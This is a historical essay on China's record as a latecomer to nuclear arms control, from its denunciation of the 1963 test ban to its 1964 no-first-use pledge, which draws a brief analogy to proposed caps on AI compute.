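# China's record as a latecomer to nuclear arms control, from the 1963 test ban to the 2026 trilateral talks, and what it predicts about limits on AI compute

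## What nuclear agreements limit, and why a latecomer may object

China exploded its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, nineteen years after the United States and fifteen after the Soviet Union. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun to write rules for nuclear weapons, starting with the 1963 test ban treaty, which China denounced. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed a ban on all nuclear explosions in 1996, and from 2019 rejected American proposals for limits covering the United States, Russia and China. In November 2026 it agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk, but not to limits. A latecomer is a state that enters a field of weapons or technology after others have built a lead and begun to write the rules. China's record is the longest available case of how a large latecomer behaves when the leaders offer it a rule.

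*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) uses "arms control" broadly, to mean any cooperation that makes war less likely or less destructive, cuts the cost of preparing for it, or reduces the role of threats and force between states. Among the nuclear agreements that fit this definition, test bans restrict experiments, non-proliferation rules restrict who may own the weapon, numerical limits restrict how many a state may have, and risk-reduction measures mostly concern how states behave and what they tell each other. A latecomer can have good reason to refuse one of these and accept another.

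### What a nuclear test teaches

A modern warhead usually has two stages. Ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium "primary" until it undergoes fission, and the energy released sets off a "secondary", which supplies most of the yield. The sequence takes a few millionths of a second. Designers can calculate what should happen and test parts of the sequence with material that will not explode, but only a full explosion tests all of it at once.

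Most obviously, a nuclear test shows whether a design works. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, most of the world's roughly 2,000 tests served to develop weapons or study their effects, and they let the testing states prove new warheads and build more sophisticated ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing* describes the explosions as displays of power as well as a way to collect data.

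Designers also learn from tests how to make a warhead smaller. Early bombs tend to be heavy. With lighter warheads, the same missile can fly farther or carry several warheads to separate targets. But making a warhead lighter means removing explosive, plutonium and casing, which gives up the margins that made the first design dependable. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's tests in the 1990s helped it develop the warhead now on the DF-31 family of intercontinental missiles. The same design may have replaced a much larger multi-megaton warhead on an older missile, the DF-5, so that one missile could carry several.

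Nuclear tests also produce data for computer models. A simulation of a nuclear explosion is only as good as the measurements used to correct it, and the best measurements come from real explosions. These data matter most once testing stops, because a state then relies on the designs and data it already has. Kristensen and colleagues judge that significantly different Chinese warheads would probably need new tests. Without them, China could still build simpler designs around an explosive package it has already tested, using advanced simulation and underground experiments that produce little or no nuclear yield.

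A ban therefore holds back a state with few tests more than a state with hundreds. The early tests in a program settle the large questions of whether the device explodes, whether its second stage ignites, and whether it will fit on a missile. Later tests mostly refine and vary designs that already work. The Arms Control Association's yearly counts add up to 347 American and 221 Soviet tests by the end of 1963, when China had carried out none.

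The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT), which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests legal, so the leading nuclear powers could keep learning from them. The United States carried out another 683 tests and the Soviet Union another 494, about two-thirds of each country's total. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arms by making underground testing routine. They also note that underground tests cost more, which is a greater burden for a poor program preparing its first test than for a rich one that has already carried out hundreds.

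The leader's own generals, however, saw a ban as a disadvantage. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that "only through an energetic test program in all environments" could the United States achieve or keep superiority in nuclear technology. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the country would run greater risks without a treaty than with one. According to Burr and Montford, the Chiefs and McNamara disagreed partly about cheating and partly about what would happen if every country stayed free to test. A ban takes away the leader's chance to pull further ahead as well as the latecomer's chance to catch up, and which side loses more depends on what each would have done without it.

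### The freeze effect

The freeze effect is that a rule applied equally to all states can preserve one state's lead, because the leader already has what the rule forbids. Suppose one state has carried out 100 nuclear tests and another 5, and both accept a ban on further tests. The totals stay at 100 and 5 for as long as the treaty lasts. If both had kept testing at ten a year, they would have reached 200 and 105 after a decade, and the leader's advantage would have shrunk from twenty to one to less than two to one. Each state gives up 100 tests over that decade, but for the latecomer they would have been nearly all of its testing experience.

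The result depends on the assumption that both would have tested at the same pace. If the leader had carried out 40 tests a year and the latecomer 2, the decade would have ended at 500 to 25. The ratio would still be 20 to 1, but the gap would have grown from 95 tests to 475. A latecomer that expected this might be better off signing.

Actual history looks more like the second case. After 1963 the United States carried out 683 tests and China 45, so China fell further behind in number of tests with each decade that testing continued. But China's 45 tests took it from no weapon to warheads fit for intercontinental missiles, while the American tests improved an arsenal that already worked. If early tests are worth far more than late ones, a latecomer can fall further behind in number of tests while narrowing the gap in capability, and so be right to fear a freeze.

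The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 was the first to ban all nuclear explosions, including those underground. China signed it on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. The treaty is not in force because it lacks required ratifications from nine states.

### Who may own the weapon, and how many

The freeze effect is most explicit in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967 and bars all others from the bomb. In return, all parties, including the five recognized powers, must pursue talks on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A state that arrives after the cutoff must give up nuclear weapons entirely, while the recognized powers give up the freedom to transfer theirs to others. How much the disarmament promise has constrained those powers is open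 to doubt. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that all the nuclear-armed states appear set on keeping their arsenals indefinitely, which they regard as contrary to the spirit of the treaty.

China first tested a nuclear weapon a little over two years before the NPT's cut-off date. It was a latecomer in tests and warheads but belonged to the treaty's privileged group, so its attitude to the NPT cannot be read as that of a state the treaty shut out.

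Numerical limits are harder to classify, because their effect depends largely on how the negotiators set the number. The United States now has roughly 3,700 warheads and China has 620. A freeze would fix the ratio at about six to one. If both sides cut by half, the ratio would stay the same, and China would be left with 310 warheads, few enough for its planners to worry about how many would survive a first strike. Under a common ceiling of 1,000, the United States would have to give up 2,700 warheads, while China could add 380.

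Washington and Moscow have used both methods, but never to limit whole stockpiles. Their first limit on offensive arms, the 1972 interim agreement, froze missile launchers at existing, unequal levels. Later treaties on long-range weapons set common ceilings. New START, signed in 2010 and expired on 5 February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons on missiles or counted with bombers. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number deployed at perhaps 34. A ceiling modelled on New START would therefore not require China to give up any warheads today.

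Such a limit would require China to give up secrecy, though, because limits of this sort come with declarations and inspections. China has never published the size of its arsenal. Disclosure by a state with thousands of warheads reveals little that an enemy could use, but a state with a few hundred may depend on the enemy not knowing how many there are or where to find them. Nikita Khrushchev had this concern when the Soviet Union was behind. He refused to let international inspectors onto Soviet territory in numbers that Washington would accept, and later wrote that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

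According to Gallagher, Chinese specialists agree that verification is an integral part of an arms control treaty, so these objections are not a principled refusal of inspection. The specialists resist demands for transparency that come without a binding agreement.

### Promises and warnings

Risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of missile launches and regular talks on doctrine, restrict a country's arsenal the least. In September 2024 China notified the United States and France, among others, before it fired a DF-31B missile from Hainan Island. This did not require China to give up any weapons or change its plans to build more. Such measures therefore neither close nor freeze the gap between a latecomer's arsenal and larger ones. A latecomer can accept them without deciding whether it will ever accept limits.

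Agreements can also limit how nuclear weapons are used. A pledge of no first use, which is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, would restrict the United States more than China. China says it needs only enough weapons to retaliate, so the promise fits its declared strategy. The United States has kept open the option of answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and it protects allies partly by that threat. If both countries made the pledge, the United States would have to give up an option that China says it does not want.

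Gallagher finds that China has consistently valued declarations of intent, rules of behavior and self-restraint, while the United States has put numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about forces first. Gallagher traces this to different ideas about what makes a country secure, and denies that cooperation advanced because China had caught up in some weapon. A less flattering explanation is that each government prefers the agreements that restrict it least. While China is behind, both explanations predict almost the same positions from Beijing, so they are hard to tell apart.

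### The five arsenals

China has been much further behind at some dates than at others. The table below gives the Arms Control Association's counts of nuclear tests, and warheads in military stockpiles as far as the sources allow. The American figures for 1964, 1996 and 2020 are official, from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). For the other four countries, the 1964 figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The figures for the middle columns come from the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, which covers 1995 but not 1996. The last column uses the worldwide count by Kristensen and colleagues.

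| State | First test | Total tests | Warheads, 1964 | Warheads, about 1996 | Warheads, 2020 | Warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1,030 | 29,463 | 11,011 | 3,750 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 29 August 1949 | 715 | 5,221 | 18,179 | 4,310 | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 45 | 310 | 234 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 210 | 4 | 500 | 290 | 290 |
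| China | 16 October 1964 | 45 | 1 | 234 | 350 | 620 |

The American test total rises to 1,054 if it includes joint tests with Britain. The warhead figures for the mid-1990s are the least reliable. The Atomic Archive gives no source for its numbers, although its American column matches the official one exactly. The older estimates that CNDP India reproduces put Russia at 25,000 warheads in 1996 and China at 400. Retired weapons may explain part of the difference for Russia. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) leaves out some 12,000 Russian warheads that were awaiting dismantlement in 1996, and other counts may include them. For China, the lower figure is the better guess, because Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate in 2006 based on new information. China's 2020 figure is also uncertain, since the Pentagon's own estimate that year was in the low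 200s.

These doubts do not change the scale of the difference. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had built 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced since 1945, while China had built about 610.

By the table's figures, the United States had about 47 warheads for each Chinese one in the mid-1990s, 11 in 2020 and 6 in 2026. Most of the change up to 2020 came from American reductions, and nearly all of the change since then has come from China building more warheads. The gap in nuclear tests has not narrowed in this way, because both countries stopped testing in the 1990s, when the United States had conducted 1,030 tests and China 45.

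### Why the record matters again

The nuclear record is drawing new interest because of proposals to limit artificial intelligence by limiting compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Such limits would apply to China while it is behind the United States. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips, and a compute cap is an agreed ceiling on how much can be used in a training run or held by a company or a state. A cap on training runs would resemble a test ban, because the leader would keep whatever it had already trained and learned. A cap on chips would resemble a limit on warheads, and Beijing would have the same reason to ask whether the cap froze present holdings or left it room to grow.

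## The 1963 Moscow treaty and China's denunciation of it

Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 that China would build nuclear weapons, while it was confronting the United States over small islands in the Taiwan Strait. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that Mao knew China could hardly neutralize American nuclear strength but believed that even a few weapons would raise its prestige. He turned to the Soviet Union, China's main ally, for technical help. The Soviets later withdrew it, which accounts for much of the anger in China's response to the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

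### A promised bomb

Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy. Shen and Xia, in *Between aid and restriction*, conclude from Chinese and Russian archives that he did so only because he needed Mao's support in a political struggle at home. The two governments signed six nuclear accords between 1955 and 1958. According to the Wilson Center, these covered, among other things, uranium mining, the training of Chinese physicists in the Soviet Union, a research reactor and a cyclotron.

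On 15 October 1957 China and the Soviet Union reached a secret agreement on "new technology for national defense". By China's account, Moscow promised a sample atomic bomb and the data needed to manufacture one, then canceled the agreement on 20 June 1959. By August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons program.

China published this account on 15 August 1963, during the quarrel over the test ban. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963), Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, compared it with the Soviet answer of 21 August. He noted that Moscow accused Beijing of leaking defense information and distorting the facts, but did not deny the charge itself. Shen and Xia confirm that Khrushchev promised a teaching model of a bomb and withdrew the promise in June 1959. Beijing said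 he had sacrificed the agreement to please the Americans before he visited President Eisenhower that September, but Shen and Xia trace the reversal to the second Taiwan Strait crisis, in 1958, which unnerved the Soviet leaders.

Moscow may never have meant to give China much help. Hughes pointed out that less than a month before the 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union had proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers should not put their weapons at the disposal of other states. He suspected that Soviet leaders offered limited help to keep China loyal, believing it would not bring China much closer to a bomb. If so, they underestimated the aid, which Shen and Xia find laid the foundation for the Chinese nuclear program.

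### Why the ban left out underground tests

The test ban talks that opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 were meant to end all nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the previous six years, and radioactive fallout had become a worldwide political issue. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had reached the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

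Underground tests were the obstacle, because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides estimated in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would still have to visit the site of a suspicious event. As Burr and Montford recount, Washington and London at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three. Kennedy was later willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go higher.

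The three powers would not need inspectors if they left underground tests out of the ban. The Americans had proposed this several times, and Moscow had refused. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would now allow no inspections at all. According to Harriman's report, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the envoys saw no point in arguing and agreed to a partial ban as a first step. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

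Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspection, though many American officials welcomed the exemption. John McCone had argued for it in 1959 as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had warned in March 1959 that allowing any tests could leave a loophole for countries still trying to build a bomb, but China later attacked the exemption as a privilege for the leading powers.

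### China's case against the treaty

China began objecting long before the treaty had a text. It sent Moscow memoranda on 3 September and 20 October 1962 and on 6 June 1963, protesting Soviet talks with Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese summary that Hughes quotes, Beijing said it would not tolerate any Soviet-American treaty "aimed at depriving the Chinese people of their right" to resist American nuclear threats, and would make its position public if Moscow signed one.

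Beijing carried out this warning on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators initialled the treaty. It called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", in the translation printed by Taiwan Today, a hostile source. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records that China also accused Moscow of betraying the Soviet people, the socialist countries and everyone who wanted peace. Beijing instead proposed a world summit on destroying all nuclear weapons.

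Much of the Chinese statement relied on earlier remarks by Soviet officials. In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, had said at the Geneva talks that a partial ban would give the West a military advantage, because it would legalize underground tests and the United States could use them to keep improving its weapons. Khrushchev had made similar remarks in September 1961. Beijing now quoted both men and asked what had changed. On 3 August *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, added that after agreeing to the Moscow talks, the Soviet government had formally told China that the Western position could not be the basis for an agreement.

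China's second complaint was that the treaty protected a monopoly. *"Nuclear Blackmail"* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, quoted a Chinese comment that the treaty "cannot restrict the United States, whereas it can restrict others". This is the freeze effect, which China expected to suffer from. On 15 August Beijing accused Moscow of first cutting off aid, then arguing against a Chinese bomb, and finally joining the United States in putting pressure on China. It also rejected the idea that socialist countries should depend on Soviet nuclear weapons for their survival.

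China's complaint about underground testing conflicts with its claim to a right to build a bomb. The natural remedy for underground testing was a ban on all tests, which would have closed every legal route to a Chinese bomb. Beijing avoided this conflict by demanding that every country give up nuclear weapons together. But the warnings it sent in 1962, while Moscow was still refusing a partial ban, were about China's right to build the bomb, so that right seems to have been the deeper concern.

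China's private diplomacy was more flexible than its public language. On 12 August Premier Zhou Enlai and Foreign Minister Chen Yi met Pakistan's ambassador, N. A. M. Raza. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Chen said China could not sign because the treaty "is targeted against us". He hoped Pakistan would stay out too, or at least attach conditions. Raza answered that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. He said Pakistan would sign, but would declare the treaty worthless unless it was quickly followed by bans on underground testing and proliferation, and eventually by the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

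Chen called this position "rather good". He even agreed that both countries should press for a ban on proliferation, although three days later his government published its protests against Soviet talks on that subject. Chen may have been thinking of India, because he also told Raza that Washington might give it nuclear weapons. But the ban Pakistan wanted would have applied to China as well.

### The Soviet reply

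Moscow had a good public health case for the treaty. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking*, published on 21 September 1963, argued that further atmospheric tests would have spread radioactive strontium and caesium, endangering people alive at the time and future generations. Later research supports the concern. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

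On the military question, the Soviet government answered that the treaty imposed identical obligations on every signatory and gave the Americans nothing new. According to a press report of its August statement in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, it pointed out that the United States had been free to test underground before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union could still do so too. This answers the charge that the treaty gave Washington an advantage over Moscow, but not the charge that the same rule burdens a country new to nuclear weapons more heavily.

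Moscow and Washington both understood the freeze effect years before Beijing complained about it. According to Burr and Montford, Soviet diplomats argued for a test ban in the mid-1950s by saying it would hinder countries without nuclear weapons, which could not develop them without testing. State Department analysts concluded in March 1958 that Moscow probably saw a ban as a way to stop or inhibit a fourth nuclear power with little sacrifice, and that a ban could help the Soviet Union resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

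China had also changed its position. Mao signed a communist manifesto in 1957 calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests, and the Chinese party signed another statement supporting a ban in 1960. But China applauded when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, as Realtime1960s' *Chinese Communists Support Soviet Nuclear Tests* recounts. The end of Soviet nuclear aid cannot fully explain why China turned against a ban, because China still publicly supported one more than a year after Moscow withdrew its promise of a bomb. By the summer of 1963, a ban was about to take effect and China was a little over a year from its first test, so endorsing a ban would have hurt its interests much more than before.

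The Soviet government had not been consistent either. According to the CIA survey, it replied on 3 August that science moves quickly and that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today".

Most governments sided with Moscow on the treaty. More than 90 states had signed it by late September, and 108 eventually did, although France refused. The signatories included most of the newly independent states whose cause China claimed to champion. According to the Soviet government, China's opponent in the dispute, Chinese delegates at an Afro-Asian meeting in Nicosia lobbied against a resolution praising the treaty but did not dare to vote against it.

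Moscow also told China that it did not need a bomb, because Soviet missiles protected the whole socialist camp. The August statement said this held as long as the camp remained "a single whole", a condition Hughes read as a veiled threat to withdraw protection. By then China had little faith in that protection. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima, a Soviet delegate said that Soviet weapons had repeatedly saved China from attack, and the Chinese delegate called this an insult.

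China wanted a bomb for status as well as security. In October 1963 Chen Yi told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". Sinha, an official in India's foreign ministry, cited the remark in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964) as evidence that China's disarmament proposals were a tactic to defeat the treaty and justify its own weapons. India was not a neutral observer, having fought a border war with China in 1962, but Chen's words suggest that a reliable Soviet guarantee would not have been enough to stop China from wanting a bomb.

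### What Washington wanted

A State Department spokesman publicly rejected the charge of collusion as propaganda meant to hide China's isolation (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, 16 August 1963). American records released decades later show that China's suspicion was partly right.

Burr and Richelson report that in January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the "primary purpose" of the test ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He thought Moscow might share this aim. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

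The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might make China sign. Their report of 29 April listed options without recommending them: propaganda, sabotage, blockade, invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic", since China could sign under pressure and then break its word. He thought blockades or conventional attacks would work better with Soviet help or approval, but the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would be interested.

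Civilian officials kept trying. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May and got no response. The journal of Glenn Seaborg, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes a 21 June White House meeting on the test ban. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces the journal's passage on an "accidental drop", which officials had removed from the version the government published.

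On 15 July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program himself or accept American action. Khrushchev declined to discuss it. He would not isolate Beijing while France also stayed outside the treaty, he played down the quarrel with China, and he predicted that nuclear weapons would make the Chinese "more restrained". He had political reasons for caution, since a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off talks in Moscow and he could hardly plan action against another communist state with American envoys in the city.

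*People's Daily* was therefore wrong to describe "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple". Kennedy had wanted something of the kind, and Khrushchev had turned him down. Khrushchev was more willing to put political pressure on China. In a report on 18 July, Harriman inferred that Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible so that China would stand alone. Hughes reached much the same conclusion in September from Moscow's propaganda. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political position "more difficult and delicate".

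American planning continued without Moscow. On 31 July, the day of China's first statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese program with conventional weapons. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down, and officials set up a joint group to study the idea. The Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

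Bundy later insisted that all this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The December plan and the group set up with Taiwan are hard to reconcile with that, although no document shows that Kennedy approved an attack. American intelligence wrongly believed that Baotou housed a plutonium reactor, and it greatly underestimated progress at Lanzhou, the plant that was enriching uranium for China's first bomb.

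### A wedge between allies or a brake on the bomb

Historians disagree about how far Washington intended the treaty to divide the communist powers. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang, 2020), a University of Chicago master's thesis, describes the usual view, which Gordon Chang set out in 1990, that Kennedy pursued a "wedge strategy" and the test ban was its high point. Lorenz Lüthi also sees the talks as a tool for driving China and the Soviet Union apart, but only from late 1962. Wang argues that Kennedy wanted to exploit their quarrel to stop China's bomb, and did not particularly want to deepen it.

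The disagreement is over what Washington hoped the Soviet Union would do. To restrain China, Moscow needed to keep some influence in Beijing, which a complete break would have destroyed. Wang adds that American officials remained unsure how the quarrel would develop. Former officials interviewed by another historian, Wan-chin Tai, also denied intending to drive the two countries further apart.

Kennedy's statement in January and his instructions to Harriman in July fit Wang's account better, because both concern the Chinese bomb. But the two aims overlapped, since asking Moscow to help disarm its ally invited a rupture between them, whether or not Kennedy wanted one for its own sake. Washington also tried to prevent a reconciliation. In September Bundy warned Chiang Ching-kuo against any operation that might bring Beijing and Moscow back together.

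China was only part of Kennedy's reason for wanting a treaty. He was under pressure at home and abroad to stop atmospheric tests, and in March 1963 he said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A treaty that discouraged countries from acquiring them would have appealed to him even if China had had no nuclear program.

### What the treaty did to China's program

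The three powers could not legally sign away China's rights, whatever they intended, because the treaty bound only the states that joined it, and China did not join. Hughes told Rusk in September 1963 that the treaty "does not retard" Chinese weapons development but "casts some onus" on Beijing for continuing. China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

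The charge that the powers wanted to defend a monopoly has more support. The treaty did make it politically harder for a newcomer to begin testing in the open, but not hard enough to stop a government that already had an enrichment plant, had lost its ally's help and was prepared to be unpopular.

Some American officials had begun to doubt that stopping China from getting the bomb mattered so much. In October 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a long study concluding that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. He expected China to use nuclear weapons first only if its territory was under serious attack. He thought Beijing wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on China and would remain as cautious about war as before.

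## The 1964 test, the no-first-use pledge and the call for total disarmament

China denounced the test ban treaty in a statement of 31 July 1963 and proposed its own plan in the same document. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*, every country would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons. Countries would also destroy their existing nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the institutions that developed them.

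China listed four measures to take first. Countries would dismantle all their military bases abroad and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept there. They would create nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and an Asia-Pacific region that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. They would stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data needed to make them. Finally, they would end all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government on 2 August to propose a summit on the whole plan.

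Parts of it were not new. Zhou had earlier suggested a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the western Pacific, and in August 1960 the State Department dismissed the idea as "meaningless propaganda", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Rejects Chinese Call For Pact*.

China also took the plan to the Americans in private. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors to Poland met regularly in Warsaw. On 7 August 1963 the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, gave his American counterpart, John Cabot, a draft joint announcement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), the two governments would together propose the Asia-Pacific zone, and the United States would withdraw all its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. China would have had to do nothing beyond joining the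 proposal. Cabot replied that his government wanted general disarmament but that it was impossible without verification.

### The bomb and the pledge

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in its far west. American officials expected a test, and Dean Rusk had said publicly on 29 September that one might come soon. But American specialists had predicted a plutonium bomb, and were surprised to find that China had used uranium-235. They could not at first work out where it came from (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

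The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, gave two aims: to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and to eliminate nuclear weapons. China argued that the first would lead to the second. In its view, countries that alone have the bomb are "very haughty" and see no reason to give it up, but once their opponents have it too, nuclear threats lose their force and abolition becomes more likely. The precedent was discouraging, since the Soviet Union had broken the American monopoly in 1949 and both countries had kept building weapons.

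China then promised that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. It made no exception for an invasion of its territory and did not ask other countries to promise the same. It again called for a world summit on complete prohibition. As a new first step, it proposed that the nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, agree not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. Taken literally, this agreement would go further than no first use, because it would also rule out nuclear retaliation.

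China no longer proposed the four measures of 1963 as first steps. The most telling omission was the ban on all tests, which China had proposed in July 1963, when it had no bomb to test. By October 1964 it had a working device and many tests still to carry out, and it said only that it understood the "good wishes" of those who wanted testing to stop.

### What each proposal would have cost

| Proposal | Cost to the United States | Cost to the Soviet Union | Cost to China |
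|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prohibition (1963 and 1964) | About 29,000 warheads, and its counterweight to larger communist armies | About 5,000 warheads, though its army would then count for more | Its bomb program |
| No foreign bases (1963) | Its bases in Europe and around China | Its bases in Eastern Europe | Nothing |
| Nuclear-free zones (1963) | Its nuclear weapons in Western Europe and the Pacific | Its nuclear weapons in the Far East | Its bomb program, if the Asian zone took effect |
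| No transfers (1963) | Plans to share nuclear weapons with allies | Little, since it had cut off China | Foreign help, which it had already lost |
| End to all tests (1963) | Underground testing | Underground testing | Any chance to test a first bomb |
| Mutual non-use (1964) | The nuclear threat protecting its allies | The same kind of threat, which it needed less | A threat it could hardly carry out |
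| China's own no first use (1964) | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | The option of striking first |

Nearly every item would have burdened the United States most. The Soviet Union had itself long called for an end to foreign bases and a ban on using nuclear weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a once-confidential history of its work under President Johnson, called both ideas completely unacceptable to Washington. A ban on transfers was also awkward because Washington hoped to create a "multilateral force" of nuclear weapons that NATO members would own and run together.

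The United States opposed a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, where the Soviet Union kept no nuclear weapons at the time, because only NATO would have had to remove any. But by the end of 1963 the United States accepted such zones in regions where nuclear weapons played no part in existing defenses, and it later signed a protocol to the Latin American treaty of 1967. That treaty put one part of China's plan into effect in Latin America without China's help.

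Another difficulty with complete prohibition was that nobody knew how to verify it. The United States had withdrawn its own early plan for abolition in 1955, after deciding that it could no longer verify the destruction of every weapon. China did not mention inspection in its 1964 statement.

The two measures that would have hurt China most, the test ban and the Asian zone, both date from before its first test. The measures it offered afterwards would have hurt it much less. Three days after the test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Robert McNamara told congressional leaders that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons in the survivable part of its alert force, and that 800 would be enough to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. A Chinese first strike would have been suicidal, and State Department planners judged it "highly unlikely"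 for that reason.

Some American officials worried about a Chinese bomb even if China kept it only for retaliation. Minutes from October 1964, published by the National Security Archive, record one of them, a Mr Gardner, saying that the real problem was that China's bomb might neutralize America's deterrent, or that others might believe it did, rather than Chinese first use. China could keep its no-first-use pledge and still make it more dangerous for the United States to use nuclear weapons first in Asia.

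### Replies, and the exchange of 1966

Alexei Kosygin, who had just replaced Khrushchev as Soviet premier, was the only leader of a nuclear power to answer the 1964 proposal favorably. This required little of Moscow, given its existing policy. Meanwhile, on 20 October, the Soviet ambassador in Washington suggested to Rusk that their two countries extend the test ban to all environments. China would then have faced a treaty banning every kind of nuclear test.

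French President Charles de Gaulle tried without success to interest China in a conference of only the nuclear powers and in verified cuts to missiles and bombers. India sent what the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called a caustic reply, and its prime minister publicly raised the question of protection against nuclear attack. The United States did not reply to China. President Johnson instead gave a speech supporting test bans and non-proliferation. He promised that countries that did not seek the bomb would have American support against nuclear blackmail if they needed it.

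Some of Johnson's staff wanted to go further. On 28 October James Thomson of the National Security Council staff urged the White House to show that it was willing to discuss nuclear arms control with China during 1965 or 1966. He was virtually certain that China would soon join such talks.

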